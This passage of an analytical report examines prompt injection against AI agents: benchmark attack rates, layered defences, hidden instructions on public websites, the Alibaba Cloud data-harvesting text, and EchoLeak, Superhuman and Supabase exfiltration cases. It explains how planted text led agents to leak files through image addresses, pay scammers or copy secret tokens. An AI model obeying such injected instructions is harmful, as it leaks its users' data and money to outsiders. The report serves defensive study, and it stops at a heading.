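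Comparisons within one test are safer, especially when another test gives the same ranking. Opus 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's July benchmark (2.0% against 20.0%) and on PromptArmor's (10.0% against 33.3%). The two organisations used different attacks and have different commercial interests, so their matching rankings are better evidence than any of the four numbers alone.

None of these rates measures how often agents meet such attacks in ordinary use, although researchers have found hidden instructions on public websites.

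### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

It is tempting to convert these figures into a common rate per attempt. For Opus 5, Gray Swan's July benchmark gave a 2.0% chance of at least one success within 15 attempts. If each attempt had the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, then

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.02,

so p = 1 − 0.98^(1/15) ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13% per attempt. The measured rate for a single attempt was higher, at 0.2%. Independent attempts at that rate would have succeeded about 3.0% of the time within 15 attempts, not 2.0%.

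The same calculation is also wrong in other cases, often by a larger margin. The table includes an older Gray Swan result from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | Success rate for one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted rate if independent | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan (July 2026) | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
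| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan (July 2026) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8, browser, no safeguards | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 63% |

Repeated attempts are not independent because they share a model and a scenario. Some scenarios are easy for an attacker and others almost impossible, so successes cluster. In an extreme case, every attempt would succeed in 2 scenarios out of 100 and none would succeed in the other 98. The success rate would then be 2% after either one attempt or 15. Successes were also clustered in the browser results for Opus 5 without safeguards, where about 48 of 1,290 attempts succeeded, all in 11 scenarios.

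An adaptive attacker can have the opposite effect on the numbers, because learning from each failure makes later attempts more likely to succeed. The formula ignores this as well.

An attacker can also send the same email to 1,000 companies. If each has a 0.2% chance of falling victim, the average number of victims is two, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if the companies all use the same model, the actual number could be far from two. The email may fail everywhere, or it may be one of the rare texts that work about half the time, in which case it could succeed against hundreds of companies.

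### Training, classifiers and permissions

Developers combine several safeguards because each one misses some attacks. The first is training. During reinforcement learning, Anthropic places injected instructions in simulated web pages and rewards the model for refusing to follow them. The protection applies wherever customers use the model, but the model learns only a tendency to refuse, which a new kind of attack may overcome.

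Classifiers, separate models that sort content into safe and suspicious, add a check that doesn't depend on the agent's own judgement. Anthropic's classifiers scan for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic tested its browser extension against an attacker who had 100 attempts in each environment. The attacker's success rate was 8.0% against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The original safeguards had therefore achieved very little, which customers could not have known without these figures. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft also uses several layers of defence, including hardened system prompts and "spotlighting", a technique that sets untrusted text apart from the rest of the input.

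Safeguards can also interfere with one another. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that screens for dangerous cybersecurity requests and passes them to the older Opus 4.8, which is less resistant to prompt injection. Prompt injections in coding tasks often trigger this classifier. In the test with the stronger Shade attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack on Fable 5.1 occurred in a request that Opus 4.8 handled. Anthropic says it is working on the problem.

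Site permissions limit where an agent can go and what it can do there. If the purchasing agent can open only the websites of approved suppliers, it won't read a page an attacker has set up elsewhere. This protection doesn't rely on the model's judgement. However, outsiders may still write advertisements or reviews on approved sites, and the restriction makes the agent less useful for tasks such as finding a new supplier.

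### User confirmation and approval fatigue

With user confirmation, the software pauses before an action such as a payment and asks the manager to approve it. This can stop an attack that has got past every other safeguard, if the manager notices that something is wrong.

That becomes less likely as requests pile up, because people who have approved a long run of harmless requests tend to start approving them without reading, a habit called approval fatigue. If the purchasing agent asks for approval 40 times a day and is successfully attacked once a year, the manager will approve about 10,000 legitimate requests for every malicious one.

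A malicious approval request may also look normal. In Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, the harmful action always belonged to the kind of work the agent was already doing. A manager who has asked for air filters, for example, expects to see an order for them. The agent's explanation is unreliable because the attacker may have influenced it, so the approval request should show the actual recipient, amount and account number from the tool call.

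Reducing the number of approval requests would help more than making them clearer. A company could have the agent ask for approval only when a mistake would be expensive or hard to reverse, such as the first payment to a new account, and let it handle routine orders within a spending limit. The company could also let a classifier make most of the decisions, as auto mode does in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where it is now the default. A classifier isn't subject to fatigue, but an attacker who finds a way around it can use the same method on every customer.

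### Can training solve the problem?

In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan had given much the same reason for pessimism as David C in an essay quoted by Willison (2025). They added that an attacker can imitate any signal that developers teach the model to trust.

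Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), found Opus 5's resistance to prompt injection more exciting than any of its other scores. In the browser test without safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5 on the same scenarios.

The disagreement is partly about what "solved" means. Parameterised queries solve SQL injection however clever the attacker is, but no result from 2026 offers that kind of guarantee for a language model. The zeros in the browser test depended on auto mode and on attacks that testers had first developed against an older model. The stronger Shade attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in every coding scenario, even with scanning on. These results fit Ye and colleagues' suspicion that models mostly memorise familiar attacks.

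The best evidence for training as a defence comes from the same coding test. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of the attacks in them succeeded. But the cybersecurity classifier had already diverted most of the other requests to Opus 4.8, possibly including the attacks most likely to work. The result is promising but hard to interpret until someone runs the stronger attacker against Fable 5.1 without that diversion.

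So far, the 2026 figures support OpenAI's view that a complete solution may never come, but they also show that developers can make attacks much rarer. Whether that is enough depends on what the agent can do. Most people can tolerate a one-in-a-thousand chance of a distorted news summary, but that risk is much harder to accept when the agent can pay invoices, because the attacker chooses when to try and how much to ask for. A spending limit enforced by ordinary software caps the loss even when the model follows the attacker's instruction.

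## Hidden instructions found on public websites in 2026

To judge the danger of hidden instructions, researchers need to know how many web pages contain them, how often agents read and obey them, and what harm follows, in addition to laboratory success rates. In 2026, researchers learned a good deal about how many pages contain such instructions, but little about how often agents read and obey them or what harm results. None of the surveys and incidents below includes a confirmed victim.

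### Searching the public web

Google published a survey in April 2026 based on Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Google first used software to search for typical phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Most matches were in articles and research papers that only discussed prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and people checked the results.

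The hidden instructions Google found included pranks, advertising, requests to add context to AI summaries, and attempts to keep AI systems away. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. A few instructions aimed to steal data or delete files, but these were mostly crude, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the number of pages behind that percentage, so the absolute increase is unknown.

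For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and Acharya (2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, some 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases. After checking the matches, partly by hand, they confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Those pages came from only 285 hosts (roughly, websites), because many sites repeated an instruction on many pages. Adding results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts.

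In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had planted 81% of the instructions themselves. 18% were in material that a site hosted for others, such as job advertisements, and only 2% were in comments and similar posts. The instructions also tended to last. Of the Internet Archive's copies of these pages from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection.

### What the instructions were for

Khodayari and Acharya sorted all 15,387 instructions by apparent aim. Some had more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total.

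| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the AI's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Many of the instructions are defensive. A website owner may want to stop AI companies from copying personal profiles, or an employer may want to know which job applications came from an agent. Such instructions can still disrupt an agent doing honest work for its user, but they are much less serious than theft. The promotional instructions resemble those companies have tried to plant in assistants' memories. The most destructive instructions were 157 attempts, counted in the first row, to make an AI system run harmful commands,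 such as deleting files or database tables.

The researchers tested 100 of the instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. The models followed the instructions 3.9% of the time when software had reduced the page to plain text, and 1.1% of the time when they received the page's HTML, which can reveal that a passage is hidden from human readers. In six cases, a model warned about the instruction and followed it anyway. These tests involved only summaries, so they don't show how often a complete agent would take a harmful action.

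### Forcepoint's ten sites

The security company Forcepoint also reported on live websites in April 2026. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten sites that the company found when its monitoring systems flagged phrases common in prompt injections. The report does not give the number of pages searched, so it can't show how common such sites are.

The hidden instructions on one site were written to obtain a $5,000 PayPal payment, and those on another to obtain a donation. Others were written to obtain a secret access key, delete files or send an agent to a website's administration page. The rest were mainly written to promote a site or its author, or to stop AI systems from answering.

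Some of these instructions seem less malicious than Sewani suggests. One "denial of service" attack cites copyright to stop an AI system from answering questions about a page. Khodayari and Acharya would probably have classed it as copyright protection. The request for an access key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest, so it may be part of a puzzle.

Sewani takes the reuse of wording across sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and Acharya also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of all instructions. But the common templates include requests for random numbers and claims that AI systems have no permission to use a page. Many site owners may therefore have copied one another.

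Sewani concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but the report does not identify an agent that obeyed or anyone who lost money or data.

### Zscaler and the $3 licence

The clearest evidence of criminal intent comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026. Zscaler examined two scams rather than surveying the web. It then traced one of them through an account on the code-sharing site GitHub to ten repositories that linked to similar websites.

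One website posed as documentation for a piece of Python software. Its operators filled it with keywords so it would rank highly when a developer or a developer's agent searched for help with an error. They hid text instructing agents to fix the error by buying a $3 licence, by card or with about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. They also asked human visitors for the same payment on the visible page, so the scam did not depend on agents.

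Zscaler found that the scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested. The company suspects that the money came from earlier scams, so the payments aren't evidence that any agent paid.

To test the site, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make simulated payments with no spending limit. The agent paid when running on four of the 26 models tested: two versions of Meta's Llama, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This shows that the site's text could work on an agent with unrestricted access to money, which is the least protected kind.

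The other scam imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site as official when Zscaler supplied it with other websites but not the real DeBank, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when given only the fake site. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when Zscaler also supplied the real one for comparison.

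### How far the counts show danger

Several accounts of these findings described planted text as successful attacks. AI News (2026) said Google's researchers had warned that web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' agents, although Google had reported only attempts. Freestone (2026) wrote in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* that attackers were using the technique against AI systems in production. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs an incident database whose AI-generated summary, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), lists financial losses that Zscaler never reported.

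Security companies have a reason to encourage this confusion. Forcepoint and Zscaler end their reports by promoting their own protection against such sites. Forcepoint advertises its ten finds as "working attacks", and Zscaler describes its sandbox results as "measurable real-world impact". The discoveries are still useful, and both companies published the sites' addresses so others could check them. Google has mixed interests, since it sells AI models and needs them to look safe.

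The counts of planted text are probably too low, because the searches relied on known phrases and missed most pages behind a login. A site can also show a hidden instruction only to certain AI agents and send everyone else, including Common Crawl, a harmless page.

The counts probably overstate the danger. Many of the instructions were defensive, and about half of Khodayari and Acharya's total were in HTTP headers, which are information a server sends with a page. An agent that receives only the page's text would not receive them. Instructions were also rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains. But a single scam page near the top of the search results could reach more agents than thousands of obscure pages.

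The lack of confirmed victims is only weak evidence of safety, because none of these researchers examined the records of agents in ordinary use, and a company could easily overlook a missing $3. Better evidence would have to come from agents' logs, or from payments that match what a site requested.

### Alibaba Cloud's messages to agents

Scammers send instructions to other people's agents. In December 2026, the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud acknowledged that its own service had also done so, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

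A developer had been using an agent to look up cloud resources through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool, a program operated by typed commands. After about an hour, queries about servers, databases and billing began to fail. Some returned 7,153 bytes of English text written for the agent. The text claimed to come from an "analysis proxy" and asked the agent to send back:

- the user's login name on the computer and the email address attached to their code;
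- the computer's public internet address and, if it was a rented cloud machine, its provider, region and identifier;
- the agent's name and model, which it was to look up in local settings and configuration files;
- the address of the project's code repository;
- the agent's task, operating instructions, limits and permitted tools.

The queries required none of this. According to *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (Cornelißen, 2026), the text told the agent that its requests would be rejected if it refused and that further requests would be unlocked if it complied.

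The developer thought someone might have tampered with the connection, so he repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate, the digital proof of its identity. The certificate was valid for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. The text appeared only when a request included the official tool's exact identifying string. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour, but Alibaba Cloud soon confirmed in its statement where the text had come from.

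In that statement, posted on the social network Weibo on 2 December, the company called the text a security countermeasure. It said frequent calls from an AI agent had triggered an anti-abuse policy. The questions were meant to help distinguish suspicious automated traffic from normal use, and the company said it would use the answers only for security. It promised to use such countermeasures in future only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop delivering them as prompts.

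The explanation is incomplete, because the developer could trigger the text with a single request. His earlier hour of heavy use may have caused him to be flagged, but nobody has established that. Cornelißen reports that, as of 7 December, Alibaba Cloud had not confirmed that the change was in place. Cornelißen also reports that James Kettle, a researcher at the security company PortSwigger, had published the same text about 40 minutes before the developer's queries began to fail. Kettle's AI testing tool had received it from a different target, and a connection between the two cases remains unconfirmed.

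The developer sent none of the data, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. The company has not said whether it received any. Detecting abusive bots is a legitimate aim, and most of the bot detection that Khodayari and Acharya found only asks an AI system to reveal itself, for example by including a certain word in its reply. But Alibaba Cloud's service tried to get an agent to search its user's computer and hand over information without the user's consent. If an agent had complied, the adversarial input would also have caused a privacy breach.

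### Why a list of trusted sources would not have helped

Companies often give agents an allowlist of sites the agents may read from or send data to. Any sensible allowlist for this developer would have included Alibaba Cloud's domain, since the agent's whole job was to query it. The text came from that domain with a valid certificate. As Cornelißen points out, the reply address was on the same domain, so a filter on outgoing traffic would also have let the data through.

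An allowlist can establish who sent a message, but not whether the agent should follow the instructions in it. The developer needed Alibaba Cloud's data about his servers, but he didn't need to give the company any authority over his agent. Even a company with a good reputation may have interests that conflict with its customers', and here the company wanted to investigate the customer.

The episode could also make other attacks more convincing. If established companies send agents security questionnaires, a criminal's fake one looks more normal, and developers may be tempted to train their agents to cooperate with such checks.

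Cornelißen recommends that the software around the model permit file access and outgoing connections only when the user's task requires them, never because of instructions in a tool's output. Labelling the output as untrusted is not enough. The model in ARTEX, a framework for testing computer security with AI, ran an injected command despite such labels. Developers can also keep secrets out of the agent's environment and give it short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. Running the agent on a separate machine without the user's personal files greatly reduces what it can reveal.

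### Reading widely, acting narrowly

A company that wants its purchasing agent to find new suppliers can't limit the agent's reading to an allowlist. It can let the agent read almost any page but allow it to log in, submit forms or make payments only on a few approved sites. The agent might still believe a false claim on an unfamiliar page, but it could not place an order there.

A company should approve the recipient of a payment as well as the website. The $3 licence had a checkout link on Stripe and the $5,000 request used PayPal, and a company might already allow both services. Zscaler's DeBank test suggests also giving the agent the official addresses of important services instead of having it search for them.

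Separating browsing from accounts limits the harm if the agent obeys a hidden instruction. The agent does its research in a browser session with no logins, saved cards or access to the company's email. An instruction to open an administration page is then mostly harmless, because the agent has no administrator's login. A second session, which can make payments, receives only the results it needs, such as the product, price and seller, because whole passages of text could include a hidden instruction. However, this separation prevents the agent from seeing prices that a supplier shows only to registered customers.

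A spending limit on each payment would not have stopped the $3 licence payment. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, suspects that the scammers chose small sums partly to stay within agents' limits, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. A daily limit works better against repeated small payments. A limit of $20 a day would let the agent buy six such licences but block the seventh.

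Banker recommends human approval for every financial transaction. Requiring approval only for first payments to new recipients would have worked just as well against the $3 licence scam, provided the person noticed the scam, and would have carried less risk of approval fatigue.

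## An email that could make an assistant leak files: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

An agent can research suppliers in a browser session that has no access to private accounts. An office assistant is harder to isolate this way, because people want it to search their email and their company's files together. In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security discovered that an outsider could exploit this combined access in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. The outsider could make Copilot leak internal data by sending an employee an email, even if the employee never opened it or clicked on anything. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed it before Aim published the research in June 2025, and no one is known to have used it against a customer.

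### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Copilot is a RAG system. When an employee asks a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, Teams chats, stored files and internal SharePoint sites (where teams share documents), then gives the relevant material to a language model. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time, according to Aim's own account, Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025). Although only employees can use Copilot, anyone who knows an employee's email address can send text to the mailbox it searches.

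Aim's test email contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked a question to which the email seemed relevant, Copilot retrieved it along with internal material. The model followed the instructions, picked out the most sensitive information in its context and wrote it into the web address of an image. The browser requested that address to display the image, which sent the information to the attacker's server. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on published accounts, that the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image. Copilot's answer also did not cite the email.

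Although the attack was "zero-click", an employee still had to ask Copilot a question. It could be an ordinary one, and Copilot retrieved Aim's email for questions on various topics. The email stayed in the mailbox, so it could presumably have caused further leaks until someone deleted it or Microsoft fixed the vulnerability.

The attacker could obtain anything in the model's context, including the conversation so far, the files and messages that Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The context did not include the company's whole archive. Copilot gives employees access only to data they are allowed to see, though that can include sensitive material, as heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* points out. An attack on a finance director would therefore have been worth much more than one on a new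 intern.

### The repair, and whether anyone was harmed

Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. It first tried to repair it in April 2025, found related problems in May and finished the fix that month. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that this was a very long time to fix such a flaw. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to involve the right teams and explain the problem.

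Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim knew of no setting that customers could have used to prevent the attack before then. Few details of the fix are public. Reddy and Gujral mention that Copilot now removes certain links and images from incoming external content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external messages in some situations.

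On 11 June, Microsoft published a notice under CVE-2025-32711, the flaw's number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to the one-sentence description reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an unauthorised attacker could obtain information over a network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both agreed that the attacker needed neither a login nor any action by the user.

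Microsoft reported that nobody had exploited the flaw, and Aim knew of no affected customers. Outsiders can't easily check this because Microsoft holds the relevant server records. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It targeted a real product, but the only known leaks took place in Aim's tests.

### Four decisions about what to trust

Microsoft had expected such attacks and built several defences. Each part of the design was reasonable on its own, but together the parts left a gap, so an email from an attacker could make Copilot send files to the attacker's server.

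| What the system trusted | Why this seemed reasonable | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside email as a source for answers | Employees ask about messages from customers and suppliers | A stranger's text entered the context beside internal files |
| A classifier that looked for injected instructions | It could stop familiar attacks | It missed Aim's email |
| A filter that removed outside links from answers | Most links to internal pages are safe | It did not recognise every kind of link |
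| A list of domains from which the browser could load images | Most belonged to Microsoft's own services | One of those services would pass a request on to an address that was not on the list |

The first decision mattered most. Ravia calls the result an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source lead the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. Someone emailing from outside the company had no access to its files, but Copilot did, and instructions in the email could make Copilot use that access. David C's rule would have prevented this, because it says a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

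The last decision shows that even conventional security software can fail here. The browser applied its list correctly, but the list allowed requests to a Microsoft service regardless of what that service would do with them.

### Willison's three conditions

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published five days after the EchoLeak research, identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

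- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control.
- It can communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry data out.

Copilot met all three conditions because it could read the employee's files, it processed the attacker's email, and data could leave through the image's address. Removing any one of these would have stopped the theft, but would also have made Copilot less useful to the user.

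Without access to private data, Copilot could still have followed the email's instructions, but there would have been nothing worth stealing. It would also have been almost useless, since companies buy it to find things in their own files. Reducing its access is more realistic, for example by removing an employee's permission to open files from a project they have left. Database permissions similarly limit the data available to agents that run queries.

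If Copilot had never read outside email, it would not have received the attacker's instructions. But then an employee could not ask it what a customer complained about last week, and a purchasing agent could not compare suppliers' offers. Outside text is also hard to keep out completely, because it also arrives in shared documents and calendar invitations, and colleagues forward it to one another.

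Without a way to send data out, the model might still have collected the secrets, but only the employee would have seen them. Blocking outgoing data would only modestly limit an assistant that mostly answers questions, because its answers would contain no images from other websites and fewer working links. Willison generally considers the ability to send data out the easiest condition to remove. It is much harder to remove from a purchasing agent, which has to send orders to people outside the company.

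The three conditions describe only data theft. A hidden instruction that makes the purchasing agent order from the wrong supplier harms the company even if no private data leaves it. The conditions are also easy to meet by accident. A user might connect one tool that reads private files and another that opens web pages, each from a different vendor and fairly safe alone. No single vendor can then prevent the combination.

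### The same leak in other products

Before EchoLeak, Willison had recorded similar flaws in more than a dozen products, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. Ravia argues that EchoLeak was still new because earlier attacks either needed the user to direct the assistant to malicious material or could extract only limited data. Several products have since had very similar flaws.

The email program Superhuman had an assistant that could summarise recent messages. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, published in January 2026, describes a test in which one unopened email made the assistant send parts of more than 40 other emails to an outsider in a single response. The program allowed images only from approved domains, but one of these was Google's document service, where anyone can create a form that collects data. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on the first working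 day after the report. PromptArmor also found that the assistant could leak data by opening web pages, so blocking images alone would not have been enough.

Companies use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build their own agents. The security company Capsule found that an outsider could make an agent email customer data to an address they chose by typing instructions into a SharePoint form, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). Capsule reported the flaw in November 2025, Microsoft patched it in January 2026, and the details became public in April. Claw Times reports that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaking.

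Capsule also reported a similar flaw in Salesforce Agentforce, a platform for sales and customer-service agents. An outsider could enter instructions in a public form for prospective customers, and the agent would later email other customers' details out. Salesforce said it had fixed "the specific scenario described" and made human confirmation the default when an agent sends email.

The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* classifies the April cases as realised harm, but the leaks it describes come from Capsule's research, not from a known theft.

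Microsoft 365 Copilot has since had similar flaws. In June 2026, Microsoft patched one that exposed email and files after one click, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool*. On 3 December, the team that discovered EchoLeak, now part of the security company Cato Networks, published Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026), which describes three more zero-click attacks. All of them began with an email, but they sent the data out by different routes: an image address, a link to a saved file, and code that Copilot ran. Microsoft had patched the flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real attacks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). The researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made", as quoted in Faisal's *An Unread Email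 Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026).

### Repairing one route at a time

Leaks can recur when a fix blocks only one way for data to get out, as happened at Salesforce. In September 2025, another security company had already leaked customer details from Agentforce through the same kind of public form. Its researchers registered an expired domain that Salesforce still trusted, and the data went there in an image address. Salesforce corrected its list of trusted domains and stopped the agent from producing links to untrusted ones, according to Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. Capsule's later attack used email, which those changes did not cover.

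Suppose an assistant has four places where an outsider's text can enter and five ways of sending data out, which makes 20 possible routes. A fix that blocks one combination leaves 19, and an attacker needs only one. Removing one of the ways out closes four routes but leaves the other 16 open.

Blocking a particular text achieves even less. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* reports that the researchers' original instructions for an earlier attack on Copilot Studio no longer worked. Their tests suggested that Microsoft had mainly trained a filter to recognise those instructions, and they doubted that agents built with the product were now safe. Willison has the same objection to products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction until it gets through.

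After three separate rounds of leaks from one flagship product in 18 months, a company should assume that its assistant has another undiscovered way to leak data, and limit what that leak could expose. The list of leaks somewhat exaggerates the problem, because researchers publish the attacks that work, and Aim and PromptArmor both sell protection against them. The quick repairs were worthwhile, because they closed holes that criminals could have used.

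### Blocking automatic loading

The simplest defense against EchoLeak is to stop the program from loading outside images in an assistant's answers. The program can show a placeholder instead, or load images only from storage that outsiders cannot use. Asking the user before loading each image is weaker, because it turns a zero-click attack into a one-click attack, and few people would be suspicious of a request to load a company logo.

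The rule has to cover everything the assistant produces, not only what appears in its chat window. In May 2026, PromptArmor showed that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. These messages could contain outside images, so opening a message could leak links to the user's files.

A rule in the user's browser also can't stop a request that comes from somewhere else. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature while it was connected to Gmail. The request carrying the data came from OpenAI's servers, so neither the user's browser nor their company's monitoring would necessarily have recorded it. The attack succeeded every time in repeated tests.

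### Restricting destinations

An allowlist can limit where an agent sends data, but Superhuman's failed because it included a domain that strangers could also use. In January 2026, PromptArmor found the same weakness in Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Cowork could send data to Anthropic's servers, so an attacker with an Anthropic account could make it upload the user's files to that account. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* describes how OpenAI's Codex also leaked test emails to a Google form before OpenAI fixed the flaw.

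A safer list approves particular accounts or pages as well as domains. It needs regular review, since domains expire and services gain new features. For email, a company could require approval only for new recipients, as with payments. This would interrupt people less than Salesforce's default of confirming email actions.

Another approach is to stop the model from composing addresses itself. Anthropic let Claude's web-fetching tool open only addresses that the user had supplied or that had appeared in earlier results, so the model could not write private data into an address. This is a strong rule because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. In July 2026, however, Willison reported that the researcher Ayush Paul had found a gap. The tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened, so the model could reveal information through its choice of links. In Paul's test, Claude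 leaked the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the tool's ability to follow such links, which makes it less useful for exploring a website.

### Keeping outside mail out of retrieval

Restricting where Copilot can send data leaves the attacker's text in the context, where it can still distort an answer. Reddy and Gujral suggest keeping that text out by default. Copilot would answer questions about the company from internal sources only, and would read outside email only when the user asked for it. While summarising a supplier's message, it would not have access to unrelated internal files.

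This would have stopped EchoLeak at its first step, because a question about an internal project would never have retrieved a stranger's email. Reddy and Gujral did not test the idea, so its effect on everyday use is uncertain. It would be most inconvenient for questions that need both kinds of source, such as whether a supplier's new offer is cheaper than the current contract. As with browsing and payments, the employee could split the work into two sessions and pass only the price between them. A less restrictive design would let the assistant use both sources but prevent private data from reaching an outsider. This requires software that tracks data through each step of the task, as CaMeL does.

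## A support ticket that could expose a private database: the Supabase demonstration

In July 2025, the security company General Analysis published a demonstration in which an agent copied secret records from a private table into a support ticket, where the customer who had opened the ticket could read them. The stolen data never left the victim's own database, unlike in EchoLeak, where private files could leave the company through the address of an image. General Analysis used a test database hosted by the company Supabase. That September, Supabase wrote in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported a leak of this kind.

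### How the agent reached the database

Supabase hosts databases for website and app developers. The databases run on Postgres, a widely used open-source database program. The developer in the demonstration worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and connected it to the database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

MCP is an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data sources. Without it, each new data source needs its own custom connection, as Anthropic explained in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). With MCP, a developer writes one program for the data source, called an MCP server, which lists the tools it offers. Any application that acts as an MCP client, such as Cursor, can then use those tools.

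The Supabase server has a tool that lists the tables in a database and another that runs commands in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. When the model writes a call to the second tool, Cursor passes it to the server, the server runs the query, and the resulting rows enter the model's context as text. The server's login determines what the query can reach.

### From the ticket to the private table

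General Analysis imagined a company that stores customers' support messages in a database table. Postgres protected the data with row-level security, a feature that checks each row against a rule before letting a user read or change it. If a table holds 1,000 tickets and a customer owns two of them, that customer's query for all tickets returns only those two.

The attacker was an ordinary customer who sent a message containing instructions for an agent. The developer later asked Cursor to list the latest tickets. According to General Analysis, quoted in Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025), the agent used a login called the service role, which ignores row-level security. It followed the customer's instructions, read a private table of integration tokens (secret keys to other services), and added the contents to the ticket as a new message, which the customer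 could read by reopening the ticket.

The customer had permission to write in only one ticket. Getting the agent to act on the message gave the customer the use of the agent's read and write access to the whole database. One MCP server met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, whereas most such attacks need a user to combine several servers. The data left through an ordinary database write, so a filter for traffic to unfamiliar websites would not have detected it.

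In a real company, the message would have stayed in the table until someone deleted it, and any agent that read the ticket in the meantime could have repeated the leak. The tokens would have kept working until the company revoked them.

A similar attack has since worked on agents at real companies, again as a test. Hackread's *Agentjacking* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Tenet planted fake bug reports for developers' coding agents to read. At more than 100 companies, agents acted on the reports and ran the researchers' test program. A malicious program could have run with the developer's permissions. This is better evidence of everyday risk than the Supabase demonstration, because the companies had chosen their agents' settings themselves.

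### The confused deputy

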